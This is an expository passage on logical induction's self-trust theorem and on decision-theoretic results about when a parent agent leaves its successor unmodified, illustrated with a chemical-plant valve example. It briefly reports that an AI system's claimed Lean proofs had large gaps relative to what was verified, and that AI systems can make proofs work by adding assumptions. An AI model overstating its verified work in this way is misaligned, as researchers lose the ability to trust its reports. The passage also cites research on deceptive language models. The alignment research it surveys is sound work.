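The self-trust theorem relates an inductor's credences on day n to its credences on a later day f(n), where f is a deferral function. A deferral function always gives an f(n) greater than n, and a program can calculate f(n) in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of f(n). If f(n) is 2ⁿ, for example, then on day 20 the inductor considers the credences it will have on day 1,048,576.

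The theorem also needs a gradual threshold, for the reason sentence D illustrated. Let pₙ be a probability and δₙ a small positive width. Let αₙ be 0 if the inductor's credence in φₙ on day f(n) is at most pₙ, and 1 if it is above pₙ + δₙ. Between pₙ and pₙ + δₙ, αₙ rises linearly from 0 to 1.

Write [φₙ] for the quantity that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false, and Eₙ for the inductor's estimate of a quantity on day n. The sentences φₙ and the widths δₙ can be any sequences that a program can generate efficiently. The probabilities pₙ may also depend on the prices so far, as long as they do so continuously. For every ε > 0, the following then holds on all but finitely many days:

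*Eₙ([φₙ] × αₙ) ≥ pₙ × Eₙ(αₙ) − ε.*

If we ignore ε and divide both sides by Eₙ(αₙ), we get roughly the trust schema for the inductor's later self. Conditional on its later credence in φ being above p, its present credence in φ is at least p.

The division gives a useful bound only if a high later credence isn't too unlikely. Suppose p is 0.95 and ε has fallen to 0.001. If the inductor assigns a 50 per cent chance to a high later credence, its conditional credence in φ is at least 0.95 − 0.001/0.5 = 0.948. If it assigns a 1 per cent chance, the lower bound falls to 0.85, and at 0.1 per cent there is no guarantee. The theorem therefore guarantees little about verdicts that would be very surprising.

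If the theorem failed, a trader could profit. Suppose p is 0.9 and the inductor's estimate of αₙ is 0.5. The theorem then requires its estimate of [φₙ] × αₙ to be at least 0.45, but suppose it is only 0.40. Bundles of shares can serve as contracts that pay [φₙ] × αₙ or αₙ. The trader buys one [φₙ] × αₙ contract for 40 cents and sells nine-tenths of an αₙ contract for 45 cents, which puts it 5 cents ahead.

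On day f(n), the trader closes its position. If the inductor's credence in φₙ is below 0.9, αₙ is 0, both contracts are worthless, and the trader keeps its 5 cents. If the credence is 0.93 and αₙ is 1, the trader sells the first contract for 93 cents and buys back the second for 90 cents, which brings its profit to 8 cents. If the inductor made the same mistake infinitely often, the trader could repeat this without limit with bounded risk.

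This goes well beyond the probabilistic reflection principle. The inductor hasn't formed the later credence yet, so learning that it will be high can change the inductor's mind. The inductor expects statements that later receive a high credence to be true at least as often as that credence implies. It also satisfies the Vingean principle, because it trusts its later self without predicting what that self will conclude. Garrabrant and colleagues proved a similar result for estimates of any quantity between 0 and 1, so an inductor comes close to total trust in its later self, with gradual thresholds in place of sharp ones.

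### Where the proof needs a single reasoner

The proof first shows that the inequality holds on day f(n), then carries it back to day n.

1. On day f(n), the inductor knows its own credence in φₙ almost exactly, as in the introspection theorem.
2. Since αₙ depends only on that credence, the inductor knows αₙ too. Its estimate of [φₙ] × αₙ is therefore close to its credence in φₙ multiplied by αₙ.
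3. αₙ is above 0 only if that credence is above pₙ, so the estimate is at least about pₙ × αₙ.
4. If an inductor's estimates will reliably satisfy an inequality of this kind later, they come to satisfy it now. Otherwise traders could buy early and sell late.

Let the successor be a separate reasoner with credence Q(φₙ) on day f(n), and let βₙ be the gradual threshold applied to Q(φₙ). Suppose the parent can read this credence as soon as the successor forms it, so the parent knows βₙ on day f(n). As in step 2, the parent's estimate of [φₙ] × βₙ is then close to βₙ times its own credence in φₙ. But step 3 fails, because if βₙ is above 0, the *successor's* credence is above pₙ, while the parent's may still be 0.3. By step 4, the parent's estimates on day n reflect the same disagreement.

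The trader's profit also disappears. Suppose it makes the same trades as before, using βₙ. On day f(n), the successor's credence is 0.93 and the parent's is 0.30. The trader can sell the first contract to the parent for only 30 cents and must still pay 90 cents for the second. It loses 55 cents overall, so the parent can distrust the successor without being exploitable in this way. The trader would do better if it could sell to the successor, but the logical induction criterion covers only trades in a single market.

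The proof thus depends on a single reasoner in three places. The later reasoner knows its own credence, that credence determines the threshold, and the earlier and later prices belong to one market. The second condition is the hardest to replace, because it guarantees that the credence that passes the threshold is also the one the reasoner uses to estimate φₙ.

### What a track record can replace

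A trader who can't resell the contracts at a profit can hold them until someone finds out whether φₙ is true. If the successor's approvals are right often enough, the trader makes money and the parent has to adjust its prices. The parent can therefore learn to trust a separate successor if it gets enough feedback.

Another theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues, about sequences that look random to efficient traders, makes this precise. Its application to a successor is our own. Suppose the parent's axioms settle every φₙ, and the parent can write down the successor's program, although it may be unable to run it in time. Consider the quantity

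([φₙ] − p) × βₙ.

This is positive when the successor approves a true sentence and negative when it approves a false one. Suppose its long-run average is at least zero on every infinite selection of questions that an efficient program can make from n and the prices so far. (The selection must be spread out enough for answers to arrive before too many new questions are chosen.) Then, for every ε > 0, the parent's estimates satisfy

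*Eₙ([φₙ] × βₙ) ≥ p × Eₙ(βₙ) − ε*

on all but finitely many days. This is the self-trust inequality with another reasoner's credences in it.

But the successor's reliability is now a premise, and it has to hold on every class of question that an efficient program can pick out. The successor that was right 97.8 per cent of the time overall but only 70 per cent of the time in emergencies would fail this condition for p = 0.95, because a program can easily pick out the emergencies.

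A long record may also contain less evidence than it seems to. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where a single unpredictable digit of π settles every sentence in a cluster. A good reasoner gives each sentence a credence of 0.5, but after a large cluster turns out to be true, the reasoner looks far too cautious. Similarly, if a successor approves 1,000 valves of one design, and the valves are either all safe or all dangerous, the parent has tested the successor's judgment only once.

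### Different axioms, evidence and traders

Logical induction does particularly well when the successor has stronger axioms. Suppose the parent's theorem prover uses Peano Arithmetic and the successor looks for proofs in set theory. Let each φₙ be a claim that a finite calculation would settle, such as what a simulation of the plant will output. Consider the statement "if set theory proves φₙ in at most f(n) symbols, then φₙ", where f is any computable function.

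If set theory is consistent, each of these statements is true, for the same reason that a consistent successor's Π₁ claims are true. Peano Arithmetic can also prove each one by a finite check. By provability induction, the parent becomes nearly certain of the nth statement by day n, usually long before it could finish that check.

A proof-based agent would have to complete each check, but an inductor accepts the pattern without a proof. The inductor still has no such assurance when proofs can be any length, and its credence that Peano Arithmetic is consistent approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1.

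The inductor also handles fairly well the successor that plans to close a valve when a search finds a contradiction in Peano Arithmetic. That successor claims the search will stop but gives no time limit, so no finite calculation could refute the claim. But for any computable function f, the inductor learns to give almost no credence to the search stopping within f(n) steps. It therefore expects the valve to stay open for as long as anyone is likely to care.

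Extra evidence causes no difficulty if the successor is the parent's own inductor conditioned on a report ψ, such as "the gauge reads 12 bar and is working". Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the conditioned credences also form a logical inductor, for the original axioms plus ψ, so the self-trust theorem applies to them. If the parent supposes that ψ is true, it therefore comes to trust the successor's later credences, but the theorem doesn't help the parent find out whether the gauge has jammed.

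A successor might instead have the parent's axioms and evidence but allow its traders more time each day. It could then find patterns in digits of π that look random to the parent, and rightly give 0.99 credence to a claim the parent gives 0.1. If it publishes its credences, the parent's traders can copy them and profit once the digits are computed. Without published credences or answers, the parent cannot distinguish this successor from one that sees patterns that aren't there.

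### Verdicts that nobody checks

The self-trust theorem applies even to sentences that an inductor's axioms can neither prove nor refute. The trader in the example closed its position on day f(n), when φₙ might still have been unsettled. An inductor therefore comes to trust its later credences about such sentences too.

Nothing makes two separate inductors agree on such sentences. One might settle at a credence of 0.7 and the other at 0.2, and no trader could exploit either. Each would trust its own later credences, but the theorem would give neither any reason to adopt the other's.

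The parent at the chemical plant would have a similar problem if it never opened a valve that the successor called dangerous. It would find out when the successor wrongly approved a valve, but never when the successor wrongly rejected one. To learn how often the successor wrongly rejects valves, the parent would have to open some of the rejected ones, and it would be least willing to open those the successor was most confident would cause an explosion.

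### Deciding on a particular day

A more basic difficulty is that the self-trust theorem guarantees the inequality only on all but finitely many days, so it may fail on the Tuesday when the parent must decide about valve 17. If we replace a logical inductor's credences on the first million days with any others, the result is still a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit in that time and the criterion rules out only unlimited profit. On those days, the inductor could be 99 per cent confident that every valve in the plant is safe.

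The parent can't solve this by calculating how long to wait. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for any inductor whose axioms can describe computations, no program can calculate, for every theorem φ and every ε > 0, a day after which the inductor's credence in φ stays above 1 − ε. If such a program existed, we could use it to find out whether any given sentence is a theorem:

1. Watch the theorem prover's list. If the sentence appears, it is a theorem.
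2. Meanwhile, calculate the deadline for each of ε = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and watch the inductor's credence after each deadline. If it is ever at or below 1 − ε, the sentence isn't a theorem.

One of these must eventually happen, because an inductor's credence in a sentence that isn't a theorem approaches a limit below 1. But no program can decide in general whether a sentence is a theorem of such a system, so the deadlines aren't computable.

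This doesn't rule out useful limits for a particular algorithm and a narrow class of questions, and a parent would need such a limit before relying on the theorem in practice. Garrabrant and colleagues did not offer their algorithm for practical use, and they describe its runtime as "abysmal". The theorem is better evidence that this kind of self-trust is coherent than that it is justified for any given machine.

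### The Demski–Berns project

In 2026, Abram Demski and Anson Berns were working on a theory of trust between logical inductors, based on Dorst and colleagues' results. They use logical induction to model both human progress in science and philosophy and an AI system that improves over time, and ask when people could justifiably trust the AI. They test particular proposals against a version of total trust. Berns concentrates on negative results and Demski on positive ones.

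AI systems generated much of this work, which is unpublished apart from a collection of notes, chat transcripts and recordings. Demski mostly used Claude Opus 4.8 and asked it to verify the results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. When he released the notes, he had not read the Lean proofs or even the formal statements of the theorems. He had found several large gaps between what the AI claimed and what Lean had verified, and he expected more. He was rewriting the results himself to make sure he understood them.

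Until that is finished, the notes are a source of conjectures. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions fit a real parent and successor. As Demski warned, an AI system can easily get a proof to work by adding assumptions. Here, the assumption to look for is one that already makes the successor reliable.

Demski also listed limits that would remain even if the proofs were correct. The agents in this model use a naive decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave a second, smaller prize behind. These agents take both the box and the smaller prize. They also can't commit to a policy before they see the evidence, which some decision theorists think is necessary in such cases. This could matter when a parent and successor predict each other's choices.

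The model also ignores self-fulfilling prophecies. If a successor predicts that a pump will fail and the staff therefore stop maintaining it, the pump may fail because of the prediction. The successor's record would improve even though its advice did harm. Finally, Demski describes the approach as an outer-alignment scheme only. It concerns whether the feedback rewards the right behavior, and doesn't address whether a system trained on that feedback would pursue the intended goal.

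### Arguments that later arguments can overturn

The Alignment Research Center has suggested another route to self-trust. The "heuristic estimators" in its paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* would take a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess. For example, a number near N has a chance of about 1/ln N of being prime. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, we expect about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2 up to N. Further arguments, such as the fact that x + 2 is odd whenever x is, raise this estimate by about 30 per cent. The same method predicts, with probability 1, that x and x + 1 are both prime infinitely often, unless we include the argument that one of them is always even.

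Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule out self-trust for such an estimator, perhaps because learning that an argument for φ exists would only have to raise its estimate, not establish φ. But this suggestion is far less developed than the self-trust theorem. There is an algorithm for a logical inductor, whereas the paper lists six properties that a good heuristic estimator should have and reports that no estimator is known to have all six.

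It also doesn't expect every valid argument to bring an estimate closer to the truth. If a successor told its parent only the arguments for opening valve 17, the parent could become more confident with each one, even if all of them were valid and the valve was dangerous. To rely on those arguments, the parent would need to know how the successor had chosen them.

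## What do proofs that an agent would leave its successor unmodified assume?

A logical inductor only assigns credences, while a parent also has to decide what to do about its successor. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues tried to turn Armstrong's observation about probabilistic agents into positive results about agents that maximise expected utility. Demski wrote in a comment under *Seeking Collaborators*, his invitation to join the project, that he had lost interest in getting around Löb's theorem because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and needed "much less suspicious-looking solutions".

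The theorems, which are presented as mathematical sketches, show that certain agents would leave their successors unmodified. How much this helps a parent agent depends on what the proofs assume about the successor's judgment.

### Trust as leaving an agent alone

In this theory, a parent trusts a successor if the parent doesn't prefer to modify the successor when it has the chance. Trust is relative to a list of possible modifications, so a parent with an empty list would trust any successor. The parent and successor are usually the same agent at two different times, but they can also be separate agents. They share one utility function, so the theorems don't cover differences in goals.

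An agent can be content to leave its successor unmodified without believing the successor's conclusions. Suppose a successor calls every valve dangerous and leaves them all shut. A parent that itself expects to lose by opening valve 17 has no wish to make the successor open it. The parent trusts the successor in Demski's sense, even though the successor's verdict gives it no information about the valve.

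Dorst and colleagues' theorem about delegation connects total trust to leaving a successor unmodified. If the only possible modifications force the successor to take some fixed action, a parent with total trust in the successor never prefers to modify it. But a parent can be content to leave the successor unmodified in one decision without having total trust, because total trust covers every possible set of options.

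### Deciding as if in advance

The agents in *Understanding Trust* follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. Most decision theories recommend refusing once the coin has landed heads, because paying only loses money. A UDT agent pays, because committing to pay was worth $45 on average before the flip. An agent that already acts as it would have wanted to commit itself has less reason to constrain its successor.

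Dai proposed two versions of updateless decision theory (UDT). UDT 1.1 chooses a complete policy, with an action for every possible observation, in one calculation. It is easy to prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as the world responds only to its behavior. But because that one calculation chooses every action, the parent has no second decision to trust. UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately, without knowing what the other choices will be, so it fits the Vingean principle better.

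An agent that makes its choices separately can do worse than one that coordinates them. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, learns that this is its second try, and chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it is 80 per cent confident that its other choice is red, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green $2. It will press red, but it would rather modify itself to press green both times.

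Demski and colleagues first excluded such cases by assuming that the actions in a good policy also look good one at a time. They were dissatisfied with the resulting theorem because the agent trusted itself because of what they called a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believed its own decisions were good. In Theorem 3, they tried to derive this trust from the agent's reasoning about how it makes decisions.

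### The assumptions of Theorem 3

Suppose the parent acts today, and tomorrow the successor chooses one of a million combinations of valve settings. Some of the parent's possible actions would also rewire the successor so that it uses a particular combination. Theorem 3 states that the parent won't strictly prefer any of these to the best action that leaves the successor alone. It has five assumptions:

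- Limited Self-Modification: each modification fixes what the successor does in exactly one situation, and can't force it to make further modifications.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: rewiring the successor to use a combination is worth the same as pretending to rewire it when it would use that combination anyway.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: the parent values the successor's part in the best plan, without knowing what it is, at least as highly as if it knew. ("Argmax" means the option with the highest value.)
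- Action Coordination: the parent is certain that the combination that looks best by itself also belongs to the best joint plan for today and tomorrow.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the parent is certain that the successor will follow the UDT 1.0 rule, though it may not know which combination the rule will select.

If the modifying action is "start the pump and rewire the successor to use combination 12", the proof compares that action's value with the value of leaving the successor alone.

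1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the action is worth the same as starting the pump and pretending to do the rewiring, given that the successor uses combination 12 anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best action today that involves no rewiring, given that the successor uses combination 12.
3. That is worth no more than the best pair, made up of an action for today and a combination for tomorrow.
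4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best action today, given that the successor uses "the combination from the best pair", whichever one that is.
5. By Action Coordination, this combination is the one that the successor's own rule ranks highest, so the parent can replace one description with the other.
6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the parent is already certain that the successor will use the combination its rule ranks highest. Supposing this adds nothing, which leaves the value of the best action today with an unmodified successor.

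The agent with the two buttons fails at step 5 because red looks best by itself, but the best pair is green and green. Another proof, in the paper's appendix, uses a simpler version of Faith but needs a stricter coordination assumption, that the best choice tomorrow is the same whatever the parent does today. This assumption would exclude cases like a valve that should be open only if the pump is running.

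Demski and colleagues call the limits on modification severe and expect that others could relax them. They doubt that all the limits can be removed, since an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea. At any finite time, some of the consequences are still to come. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* (2026), the follow-up paper *Communication & Trust* drops the special class of modifying actions and treats every action as having some chance of disrupting the agent's later calculations.

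### Valuing a choice before knowing what it is

Steps 2 and 3 hold because no alternative is worth more than the best one, and steps 5 and 6 replace one description with another. But in step 4, the parent moves from the value of a particular combination to the value of a combination it knows only by description.

Write V(a, b) for the utility the parent expects if it does a today and the successor uses combination b tomorrow. Let β be the description "the combination from the best pair". Faith in Joint Argmax requires that

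*max V(a, β) ≥ max V(a, b).*

On the left, the parent picks the best a, given that the successor does whatever β describes, while on the right the parent picks the best a and b together.

Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and the best pair, which uses combination 583,214, is worth 0.9. The parent would arrive at that figure if it examined the pair, but it hasn't searched through the million combinations. It thinks that the successor's choice will be good and values it at 0.85. Faith then fails. A modification that forced the successor to use combination 583,214 would be worth 0.9 to the parent, so the parent would prefer it to leaving the successor alone. (The parent might revise its 0.85 on seeing the offer, but the theorem compares values under a single set of credences.)

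The parent knows from the definition of β that no combination scores higher in the calculation. To conclude that the choice is worth 0.9, it must also know that the highest score is 0.9, which it could normally discover only by doing the search itself. It must then be willing to infer "this choice is worth 0.9" from "the calculation scores this choice at 0.9", which is the trust schema applied to estimates of value.

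Knowledge of Decision Procedure makes the parent certain of how the successor will choose, much as inspection did in the original chemical plant problem, but not of how well the choice will turn out. Faith in Joint Argmax adds the missing endorsement as a premise. An agent with unlimited computing power could satisfy this premise by computing every score, but it could then predict the successor's choice and wouldn't need a theory of trust.

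Demski and colleagues call the assumption "rather strong" and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They say it almost violates the Vingean principle, because the parent doesn't have to know the successor's choice but must estimate its quality as accurately as if it did. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, couldn't have given the exact value of its next move.

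The assumption also sets only a lower limit on how highly the parent values the successor's unknown choice. A parent that values it at 0.99 satisfies the assumption easily, even if the successor's choices are really worth 0.3. All the values in the theorem are the parent's own expectations, so an overconfident parent will leave a bad successor unmodified. The mistaken agent with the reversed list of valves could satisfy all five assumptions.

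### Whose estimates does the successor use?

In Theorem 3, the successor ranks its options by the *parent's* initial credences, because a UDT agent never updates them. The successor's decision may involve calculations that the parent hasn't done, but the two agents can't disagree about the evidence. The theorem therefore covers a parent that relies on a later run of its own calculation.

We can restate Faith for a separate successor with its own credences. The parent would have to value "whatever the successor ranks highest by its own credences" at least as highly as the best option the parent could fix in advance. The two parents from the discussion of total trust disagree about exactly this assumption, which the hopeful parent satisfies and the wary parent doesn't.

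Never updating also causes trouble for agents that learn by thinking. A UDT agent that started from a logical inductor's arbitrary early credences would base its decisions on them forever. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to act as if it had updated whenever that would benefit it. They list extra conditions on an inductor's credences that might make this possible, such as that its estimate of a sum equal the sum of its estimates. They only conjecture that such conditions would lead to a more realistic theorem.

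### An earlier attempt with changing credences

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a post online by August 2018, lets the later agent have different credences. Its agent chooses an action and a successor at every step. The post argues that, under four conditions, an agent that maximises expected utility will keep choosing successors that also maximise expected utility.

The first assumption is that the value of "I take an action" equals the value of the particular action the agent will take. A logical inductor probably meets this condition in the limit. If the two values differed, a trader could buy shares in the cheaper one, sell shares in the more expensive one, and profit when the agent acted. An agent can violate the condition if it keeps playing a coin-matching game against a predictor that always wins, and judges each option by what would have happened had it played differently.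 It comes to value "heads" and "tails" at 0.5 each, but "I play something" at 0.

The second condition is that the environment is fair, meaning that learning which action the agent takes isn't evidence that the action will work less well. The third is that the agent can calculate the next move of any rival policy and copy it. Suppose an agent is rewarded for performing a dance and only half remembers the steps. It may want to hand control to a program that knows the dance, but if it can calculate the program's next step, it can perform that step itself and stay in control. Being a logical inductor doesn't guarantee either condition, because the second depends on the environment and the third on the agent's computing power.

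The fourth condition is trust in the agent's later estimates. When the agent supposes that some sentence φ is true, its estimate of a quantity must equal its estimate of what its later estimate will be. The post notes that this is false in general. For example, say a bet pays $1 if a covered coin shows heads, and the agent won't look at the coin until next week. Supposing that the coin shows heads, the agent values the bet at $1 but expects to value it at 50 cents tomorrow. The condition is much more plausible if the later agent is certain to know whether φ is true. In the proof, φ states which action the agent takes, and the agent will know this by the time it needs the later estimate.

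The post's author thought it "extremely plausible" that logical inductors satisfy this restricted condition in the limit, but wasn't sure. A commenter pointed out that inductors don't become certain of every truth, and that the argument needs φ to be settled on the day in question, not just eventually. The author agreed that the argument assumed such fast feedback, and later became less confident that the condition held for all suppositions.

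The fourth condition has much the same effect as Faith in Joint Argmax, because the later agent's estimates rank its chosen action highest and the earlier agent accepts those estimates. Basing the endorsement on trust in later estimates is an improvement, because logical induction can at least partly explain that trust. But the explanation relies on both sets of estimates coming from one inductor, and the proof uses exact equalities, which an inductor satisfies only in the limit.

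The proof also requires that the agent always take the action it ranks highest, which rules out exploring at random. But an inductor's estimates for an action are reliable only if the agent keeps trying that action often enough, for example with a chance of 1/n on day n. If it stops exploring, its estimates for the actions it never takes can become nonsensical.

### Allowing for error

The research note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* (2026) weakens the assumption in Theorem 3. The parent may now undervalue the successor's unknown choice by up to some amount ε:

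*max V(a, β) ≥ max V(a, b) − ε.*

If the other four assumptions still hold, a modification can then be worth at most ε more than the best action that leaves the successor alone. The proof uses Faith only once, at step 4, and no later step magnifies the error. In the example with a million combinations, the parent undervalues the successor's choice by 0.05, so the best modification looks at most 0.05 better. A modification might target any of the successor's decisions, so a general guarantee must use the largest shortfall among them.

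Errors in the other assumptions add up in the same way. Suppose Action Coordination has a 1 per cent chance of failing under each of the two descriptions compared at step 5, and Knowledge of Decision Procedure has a 2 per cent chance of failing under each of the two compared at step 6. With utilities between 0 and 1, these add at most 0.02 and 0.04, bringing the total to at most 0.11.

A small violation of Faith has only a small effect on the values, but it may still have a large effect on what the parent does. An agent that maximises expected utility will take a modification that looks 0.05 or even 0.0001 better, unless making the modification would itself lose at least that much utility.

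The note then argues that for an agent that learns from repeated decisions, the average error approaches zero. That is a weak guarantee for a dangerous chemical plant. An agent that made the worst possible error on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would make only 20 such errors in its first million days, for an average of 0.00002, but it would never stop making them. The version of the argument with the fewest assumptions about how decisions interact also requires the agent to try every pair of actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently, including pairs that involve turning the wrong valve at the plant.

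The note appears only on *Welcome to my digital garden!*, the personal website of Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics. He is probably Eduard Kapelko, since he lists a paper on "cyclic ablation" among his projects, and Kapelko's *Cyclic Ablation* (2025) reported unsuccessful attempts to remove deceptive behavior from a small language model. The note's result about ε deserves more confidence than its results about learning, because it takes a few lines and a reader can check it against the original proof. The results about learning are much longer, and several rely on extra coherence conditions that Demski and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, would be enough.

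Ed claims that his agent needs no additional assumption of self-trust, because the parent values both the modified and the unmodified successor by its own present estimates and never has to accept the successor's later ones. He lists a successor that runs its own inductor as an open problem, since there would then be two sets of estimates and the proof would need a way for one agent to evaluate the other's. He suggests that *Communication & Trust* might help if the parent told the successor which kinds of judgment it had to get right.

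Demski's project with Berns is about two inductors. He has given pure decision theory a lower priority to pursue it, according to *Abram Demski*, his page on the site of MATS, a research mentoring programme.
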